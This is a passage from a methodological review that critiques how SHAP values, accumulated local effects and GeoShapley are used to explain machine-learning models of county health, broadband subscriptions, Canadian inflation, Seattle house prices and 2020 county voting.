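Yang and Vanness (2026), in *Predicting changes in U.S. county health*, chose accumulated local effects instead of SHAP values. They used XGBoost to predict how years of life lost before age 75, per 100,000 people, changed from 2015 to 2019 in 2,509 counties. The features were county conditions from 2010 to 2014, each entered as a starting level and a yearly trend. The features therefore come before the outcome, which the lung cancer study did not ensure. The model also included each county's premature mortality in 2010, because counties with unusually high mortality tend to improve anyway.

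Starting levels of obesity, physical inactivity and college attendance were the top three conditions. Yang and Vanness drew an accumulated local effects curve for each. Premature mortality rose more, or fell less, where obesity and inactivity started high and where fewer adults aged 25 to 44 had some post-secondary education.

Such curves give no single overall figure, so they also fitted a spatial regression. Each additional percentage point of adults with some post-secondary education was associated with 9.57 fewer years of life lost per 100,000 people. The coefficients for obesity and inactivity had the expected sign but were not statistically significant. The education coefficient is large in practice. A county at 60 percent, typical of the Northeast, would have about 383 fewer years lost per 100,000 than one at 20 percent, while the average county's figure rose by 496.

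This approach has advantages for a study of averages, since the curves avoid most of the rare combinations of features that marginal SHAP values rely on, and the regression gives a coefficient with a standard error. But a curve applies to all counties with the same education level, whatever their other conditions. Yang and Vanness say their results can inform policies tailored to each county, and contributions for individual counties would have suited that aim better.

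Their conclusion that "improvements" in education are associated with better health also goes beyond their data, because their leading features were all starting levels, not trends. They left out several measures of self-reported health because the values were imputed. The obesity and inactivity rates in the same data source are also modelled estimates, so the same concern applies to two of their top three conditions.

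### What a linear model would have missed

The county studies contain few findings that required a tree ensemble. In the lung cancer study, linear regression gave the same leading features. The tree models added more in the overdose studies, where they showed that risk rises above certain levels of disability and smoking and falls at the top of the vulnerability index. An analyst could have found either pattern with a curved regression term, but only by suspecting a curve in that feature.

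*Explainable AI for Trees* used a national survey that examined 23,808 Americans between 1971 and 1974. For 14,407 of them, the researchers had 79 health measurements and mortality records up to 1992, by which time 4,785 had died. They fitted a boosted version of the Cox model, which predicts the logarithm of a person's risk of dying at any given time relative to other people. On this scale, a SHAP value of 0.69 doubles the predicted risk.

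The SHAP values for systolic blood pressure showed risk rising beyond a certain pressure, as medical research had already established. High blood pressure added more risk for younger people than for older ones, and the gap between men's and women's risk was widest at about 60. The researchers suggested heart disease in men as a plausible cause of that gap but did not test this.

An ordinary linear Cox model would have one coefficient for blood pressure and one for sex, so each additional unit of pressure would multiply the risk by the same factor at 35 and at 75, and the ratio between men's and women's risk would be constant. Adding a product of age and sex would partly fix this, but 79 features form 3,081 pairs, and researchers rarely test them all. The boosted model captured these interactions without anyone specifying them, and it predicted deaths significantly better than the linear model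 over 100 random splits.

Each row is a person, so these patterns do not involve the ecological fallacy, but they don't show how much lowering blood pressure would help at each age. The people most vulnerable to high blood pressure may die before they grow old, so those who reach 75 with a reading of 180 could be unusually resistant to it. This survival effect alone could make high blood pressure look less dangerous in old age, even if treatment helped everyone equally.

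## Studies of internet access, prices, income and votes

Congress set aside about $65 billion for broadband in 2021, and the states spending it need to know why so few households subscribe in some places. An area may have no cable, people may not be able to afford the bill, or they may see little use for the internet, and each problem needs a different remedy. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities*, Xiao Han used SHAP values to distinguish between these places across 83,359 census tracts, about 98 percent of the US total.

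### Internet subscriptions by census tract

The outcome is each tract's relative gap in subscriptions,

$$g_i=\frac{m-r_i}{m}$$

where $r_i$ is the tract's subscription rate and $m$ is the national median, 89.4 percent in the survey data for 2018 to 2022. A tract where 80 percent of households subscribe has a gap of (89.4 − 80) / 89.4 = 0.105, and a tract above the median has a negative gap. SHAP values are in the same unit, so a contribution of 0.01 means a predicted subscription rate about 0.9 percentage points lower.

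The 65 features describe income, education, age, race, housing, jobs and population density, and 14 of them are products of other features, such as income times education. Han divided the country into five regions and predicted each region with a model trained on the other four.

| Model | $R^2$ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.533 | 0.763 |
| XGBoost | 0.530 | 0.762 |
| Random forest | 0.515 | 0.759 |
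| Ridge regression | 0.380 | 0.733 |
| Ordinary linear regression | −0.311 | 0.626 |

Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients of a linear model, has a much lower $R^2$ than the tree-based models but a similar rank correlation, which measures only how well a model orders the tracts. The order matters more for deciding which tracts to look at first. LightGBM had an average $R^2$ of 0.525 when tested on one held-out state at a time, but only 0.058 on Vermont. Among the 41,274 tracts with subscription rates below the median, where the money is most needed, the $R^2$ was 0.205.

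Han then trained LightGBM on all the tracts and computed SHAP values for a sample of 20,000. The product of income and education ranked first, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.0230, meaning that it shifted predicted subscriptions by about 2 percentage points on average. Next were the logarithm of median income (0.0182) and the share of adults without a high school diploma (0.0110). When Han removed the 14 products and retrained the model, it predicted just as well ($R^2$ = 0.534), and the logarithm of income ranked first with 0.030. The product of income and education had ranked first because it was included as a column.

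The model also includes median income without the logarithm, which scored only 0.0026. Any cut-off on income is equivalent to a cut-off on its logarithm, so a tree can make the same split with either column. The gap between 0.0182 and 0.0026 therefore mostly reflects which column the algorithm picked and gives almost no information about broadband.

The dependence plots show that predicted gaps rise sharply where median income is below about $35,000 and where more than 20 percent of adults have no high school diploma. A linear model would not have captured either change in slope unless the researcher had added terms for it.

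### Three groups of tracts

Han clustered the tracts by their SHAP values and named the three groups that resulted.

| | Well-connected | Affordability-limited | Rural and elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tracts | 49,417 | 21,116 | 12,826 |
| Average gap | −0.034 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| Rural | 7.6% | 3.6% | 99.3% |
| Aged 65 or over | 17.4% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Poverty rate | 8.5% | 25.2% | 13.8% |
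| No high school diploma | 7.4% | 20.0% | 12.3% |

Han suggests looking into subsidies and training for the second group, and into new networks and help for older people in the third. But Han concedes that the result is "still substantially a rurality partition", with the remaining tracts divided by poverty and education. An official could draw nearly the same map without fitting a model, by grouping the rural tracts together and splitting the others by poverty rate.

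Han chose three groups because they were easier to interpret, although a standard measure of how well clusters separate favoured two, rural and other (0.40, against 0.35 for three). A different clustering method, also set to three groups, agreed poorly with the first, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The rural split is also hard to reconcile with the SHAP ranking, in which the highest-ranked feature related to rurality is population density, in ninth place with 0.0030.

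The model has no data on which companies serve a tract or what they charge. Living in a rural tract is a proxy for missing cables, weak competition, difficult terrain and other features of rural areas, so the SHAP values can't show that the third group needs new networks. For the same reason, they can't distinguish people in the second group who can't afford a subscription from those who don't want one.

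Choosing tracts by predicted gap works slightly better than choosing them by income. The 10 percent of tracts with the highest predicted gaps contain 38.0 percent of the national shortfall, while the 10 percent with the lowest incomes contain 35.2 percent. However, the survey already publishes each tract's subscription rate, and choosing by the actual gap captures 49.8 percent. Han recognises this and says the work's value lies in the breakdown of each tract's prediction. So far, that breakdown ranks predictors and sorts tracts, and Han leaves it to pilot programmes to find out which remedy works where.

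### A Phillips curve from 172 months

The *Phillips curve* is the tendency of inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower. Economists disagree about how steep it is and whether it bends. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) infers its shape from the SHAP values of an XGBoost model of monthly Canadian inflation from January 2012 to April 2026. The model predicts the next month's inflation rate from 35 features, which cover the previous twelve months of inflation and unemployment and the time of year.

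The curve plots the SHAP value of the latest unemployment rate against that rate. It is flat or slightly rising between 5 and 6.5 percent unemployment, then turns down. Above about 10 percent, unemployment lowers predicted inflation by 0.25 to 0.30 percentage points. A steep section at high unemployment would be a new finding, because earlier US research found the relationship steepest at low unemployment. But Canadian unemployment exceeded 10 percent only during the pandemic in 2020, and Agyekum warns that the steep section rests on a small number of months.

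A separate plot for each period was meant to check this. The 2020 shock has no plot for lack of data, but the reported sizes of the other three periods (96, 36 and 27 months) add up to all 159 months in the model, so one of those periods must include the pandemic months.

Another problem is that the model fits its training data almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.999. To measure forecasting ability, Agyekum repeatedly trained each model on past data and predicted the months that followed. The table compares the models' typical errors, in percentage points of inflation, with those of ARIMA, a standard linear method that here forecasts inflation from its own past values.

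| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.486 | 1.089 | 1.783 | 3.320 |
| XGBoost | 0.920 | 1.156 | 1.294 | 0.943 |

XGBoost was much better at twelve months and much worse at one month, yet the SHAP values are for the one-month model. That model's typical error, 0.92, is three times the largest contribution of unemployment on the curve. It would have been better to explain the twelve-month model.

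Past inflation dominates the ranking. The latest inflation rate has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.57, while the most important unemployment features score about 0.05 each. Part of the gap arises because inflation here is the change in prices over twelve months, so this month's figure and next month's share eleven months of price changes. The unemployment score is also spread over twelve very similar columns. Adding the twelve SHAP values within each month before drawing the curve would show the effect of unemployment in the model better than plotting one column.

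Using months instead of places causes problems beyond the smaller number of rows. Among 3,000 counties, high unemployment occurs in many settings, such as farming areas, old factory towns and college towns, and a model can compare them. The 172 months of Canadian data include only one episode of very high unemployment, which coincided with lockdowns and a collapse in spending, so the effect of unemployment can't be separated from the effect of the pandemic. Consecutive months also resemble each other, so the data contain far fewer than 172 independent observations, and resampling single months would understate the uncertainty.

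Agyekum refitted the analysis with a random forest and got a curve of similar shape, but both models were trained on the same 2020 months, so this can't show that the bend would occur in another recession. In a linear test, past unemployment did not significantly improve forecasts of inflation at any lag up to twelve months. The SHAP values describe only how one model used unemployment, so they don't settle the question about the Phillips curve. A Shapley regression on months outside the training data would have been a useful check on whether even that use was more than noise.

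### Location as one player

With data on many places, researchers can examine whether a relationship differs from one place to another, which a single national time series does not allow. Geographers usually do this with geographically weighted regression, which estimates each place's slopes mainly from nearby observations. A later version, multiscale geographically weighted regression, lets the neighbourhood size vary by feature.

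Ziqi Li first tested whether SHAP values could recover such varying coefficients from XGBoost. In simulated data with known effects, a model with coordinates among its features gave estimates close to those of the multiscale regression. But ordinary SHAP values split the credit for location between longitude and latitude, and the software computes interactions only for trees. *GeoShapley* (Li, 2023) removed both limits by treating all location features as one player and working with any kind of model.

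The ten-county tree can show how the method gets from contributions to a local coefficient. Suppose the second column records whether a county is in the South instead of whether it has high smoking. For a poor Southern county, the baseline is 77, location adds 3, poverty adds 8, and the interaction of the two adds 12. To get a local coefficient for poverty, one adds its own part and its interaction with location and divides by the distance of the feature from its mean:

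$$\beta_j=\frac{\phi_j+\phi_{(GEO,j)}}{x_j-\bar x_j}$$

| County | Poverty's own part | Interaction with location | Poverty minus its mean | Local coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, high poverty | 8 | 12 | 0.5 | 40 |
| South, low poverty | −17 | −3 | −0.5 | 40 |
| Elsewhere, high poverty | 8 | −3 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Elsewhere, low poverty | −17 | 12 | −0.5 | 10 |

The results match the tree exactly, since high poverty raises its prediction by 40 in the South and by 10 elsewhere. Ordinary SHAP values don't give these figures, because they assign half of the interaction between poverty and region to region.

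The formulas printed in *GeoShapley* would give a total of 29 instead of 23 in this example, because they add 6 for the interaction to the full Shapley values of location (9) and poverty (14). The regression that Li describes for the actual computation produces 3, 8 and 12, which add up to 23.

The division also fails for places where the feature's value is near its mean, because the denominator is then almost zero. Li's software avoids this by fitting a geographically weighted regression to the contributions, which smooths them over neighbouring places. Li later called the resulting coefficients exploratory, because they no longer have the properties of Shapley values.

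To test the method, Li simulated 2,500 places on a square grid. Two features had coefficients that changed smoothly over the grid, one had a constant coefficient, one had a U-shaped effect, and location had an effect of its own. GeoShapley recovered all five effects exactly when applied to the true formula. Li then trained seven models on noisy data, on which a perfect model would reach an $R^2$ of 0.975. Linear regression reached 0.757, the random forest 0.906 and XGBoost 0.964. The forest's estimated coefficients were noisy, XGBoost's were better, and a neural network's were nearly perfect. Neural networks fit smooth surfaces well, whereas trees approximate them with steps, so the ranking could differ where effects change abruptly at a border.

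County data seem dense enough for this purpose. Kiv (2026), in *Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?*, simulated outcomes at about 3,000 US county centres and trained neural networks on them. The estimated coefficients correlated with the true ones at above 0.98 for one feature and usually at 0.92 to 0.95 for the other, whose effect rose and fell in waves across the map. Plain coordinates did about as well as eleven more complex ways of representing location. These simulated effects were smooth too.

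In *Geo-SMILE*, Mohammadi and Aslansefat (2026) move groups of observations to the centre of another randomly chosen area, keep their other features the same, and measure how the model's predictions change. In tests on crime in Hull, house prices in Seattle and ride-hailing in Chicago, a simple linear summary of these moves explained 84 to 91 percent of the variation in the model's responses. GeoShapley estimates how much a county's location adds to a prediction compared with an average location, while this method estimates how the average prediction would change if the area were somewhere else. Mohammadi and Aslansefat also describe GeoXCP, which puts uncertainty intervals around each place's contributions.

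### House prices around Seattle

Li's main application of GeoShapley used 16,581 house sales in the Seattle area from 2014 and 2015. The model predicts the logarithm of the price from the house's coordinates and eight other features, such as living area, construction quality and age. XGBoost was the best of six models, with an $R^2$ of 0.908 on test data against 0.763 for linear regression. Its errors had almost no spatial pattern, with a Moran's I of 0.037.

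Location was the most important feature, lowering the predicted price by up to 43 percent or raising it by up to 123 percent from a baseline of about $431,000. The highest values were in central and northern Seattle and around Bellevue, and the lowest were in the far south. The model predicted that a house in Bellevue would cost three to four times as much as the same house in the rural south. Older houses were worth more in Queen Anne, Capitol Hill and West Seattle, but in most of the area the effect of age did not differ significantly by place.

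Li retrained the model on resampled sales to put a 95 percent interval around each contribution, which few of the health studies did. Li chose the comparison group less carefully, using 50 representative points from a clustering algorithm instead of the full data, and the baseline depends on those points.

Here the SHAP values did answer the research question, which was how much the model's predicted price depends on a house's location. They don't show why location matters. Li mentions Amazon's offices, the university, good school districts and single-family zoning, but none of these is a feature in the model, so the location term combines them all. A city council that wanted to know how much zoning adds to prices would need data on zoning, preferably from before and after a zoning change.

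*Reframing Spatial Dependence as Geographic Feature Attribution* (2025) trains a model on coordinates alone, using synthetic data and California house prices. It adds the SHAP values of longitude and latitude and compares the sum with a standard measure of whether similar values cluster together. When coordinates are the only features, the two SHAP values always add up to the prediction minus the baseline. For the California data, the sum is therefore a smoothed map of house prices with the average subtracted, which a researcher could get from the predictions without computing SHAP values.

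### Votes by county

Li also applied GeoShapley to the Democratic share of the two-party vote in 3,108 counties in the 2020 presidential election. The seven features are the shares of Black, Hispanic, foreign-born and college-educated residents, population density, median household income and the share of votes for third parties. XGBoost had a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.933. Multiscale geographically weighted regression also had 0.933, but on the data it was fitted to, so the two figures are not comparable. Li used plain five-fold cross-validation instead of holding out whole states, and the model uses each county's coordinates, so its accuracy would probably be lower in a state left out of the training data.

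The shares of Black and college-educated residents contributed most to the predictions, followed by location and population density. With the other features held constant, location lowered the predicted Democratic share in the South and raised it on the Pacific coast, in the Midwest and in the Northeast. The regression's map of the same quantity looked similar. The two methods also broadly agreed on where each feature mattered more. For example, the college-educated share had a weak or insignificant relationship with the vote in the Dakotas and a strong one in much of the West. Li reports that the link with the Black share was strong in the Mountain West but weak or absent in Arizona, New Mexico and Colorado. Those three states are usually counted as part of the Mountain West, so readers need the map to understand the finding.

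Agreement between such different models is good evidence that the regional pattern is in the data. The trees therefore added little on that point, but they did show the shape of the relationships. The predicted Democratic share rises slowly at low levels of education, then faster, and levels off at the top. Li attributes this to the political views of educated and racially diverse populations. Inferring from the curve how graduates themselves voted would be an ecological fallacy.

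Li used SHAP values to identify where the relationships differ, and intervals from 500 refits to show where the answer was uncertain. Other election work uses SHAP more loosely. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* (2024) trained boosted models to predict how segregated partisans are in metropolitan counties, and used SHAP values as importance scores for the counties' demographic and economic characteristics. This ranks the predictors, which is a reasonable supplement in a study whose main question is a different one.

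In an example from *XplainAct* (2025), an invented analyst wants to know what affects turnout and how one party could gain support. He looks at the waterfall plot for Webb County in southern Texas, from a model that predicts the difference between the parties' votes. The baseline is 32.01, and the county's 95 percent minority population contributes −72.48. After looking at this one county's plot, he is ready to recommend strategies for the next election.

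The model was not predicting turnout, so the plot can't help with his first question. *XplainAct* calls the baseline of 32.01 the national average, but no modern presidential candidate has won the popular vote by 32 points. It is presumably an unweighted average over counties, so the plot compares Webb County with a typical county, and most counties are small and rural. The "minority" column also combines Hispanic residents in Texas with Black residents in Mississippi, so the model has to treat their voting habits alike unless other features separate them. The −72.48 explains why the model's prediction is unusual, but it doesn't show which voters a campaign could persuade.

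### Neighbours with similar contributions

A map of SHAP values can look patchy because neighbouring counties with similar features end up on different sides of a split. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SX-GeoTree*, try to prevent this while the tree is growing. Instead of looking only at the reduction in squared error, their tree picks the split with the largest value of

$$\text{gain}=(1-|I|)\times Q\times\Delta$$

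where $\Delta$ is the reduction in squared error and $I$ is the Moran's I of the errors, so clustered errors count against a split. $Q$ measures whether similar places get similar SHAP values. To compute it, the algorithm compares every pair of places twice, once on their features and once on their SHAP values, and multiplies the two similarities. The products form a network, and $Q$ is its *modularity*, which is high when the network falls into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. In a second version, places are similar if a geographically weighted regression gives them similar coefficients.

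The tests used the GDP of 83 counties in Fujian province, China, and the prices of 21,613 houses around Seattle. GeoTree, the second model in the table, is an existing type of tree that can also split the map along slanted lines and ellipses.

| Model | Fujian: test $R^2$ | Fujian: modularity | Seattle: test $R^2$ | Seattle: modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
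| GeoTree | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| SX-GeoTree, similar features | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.11 |

Modularity doubled, but the tree was trained partly to maximise it, so an increase was to be expected. Kang and colleagues say the accuracy is within 0.01 of that of ordinary trees. This is true in Fujian and for the second version in Seattle, which had an $R^2$ of 0.77. The version in the table had an $R^2$ 0.03 lower than ordinary trees in Seattle and 0.09 lower than GeoTree in Fujian. Clustering of the errors fell by almost half in Seattle, from 0.104 to 0.059, and was already close to zero in Fujian. Each test fold in Fujian has only about 17 of the 83 counties, and all the models scored higher on the test data than on the training data, which suggests that the Fujian figures depend heavily on which counties fell into which fold.

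In Fujian, industrial profits, population and built-up land contributed more to predicted GDP in the municipal centres than in the outlying counties. This is nearly true by definition, since bigger places produce more and profits are a component of GDP. Explaining why some counties are richer would require a model of output or income per resident, without profits among the features.

Similar SHAP values for similar neighbours are easier to map, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a state law lowers house prices, and the coordinates are the tree's only information about which state a house is in. If houses on either side of the border are alike in every other feature, a split at the border gives similar places different SHAP values and lowers $Q$. The training rule would then make the tree less likely to use the one split that shows the law's effect.
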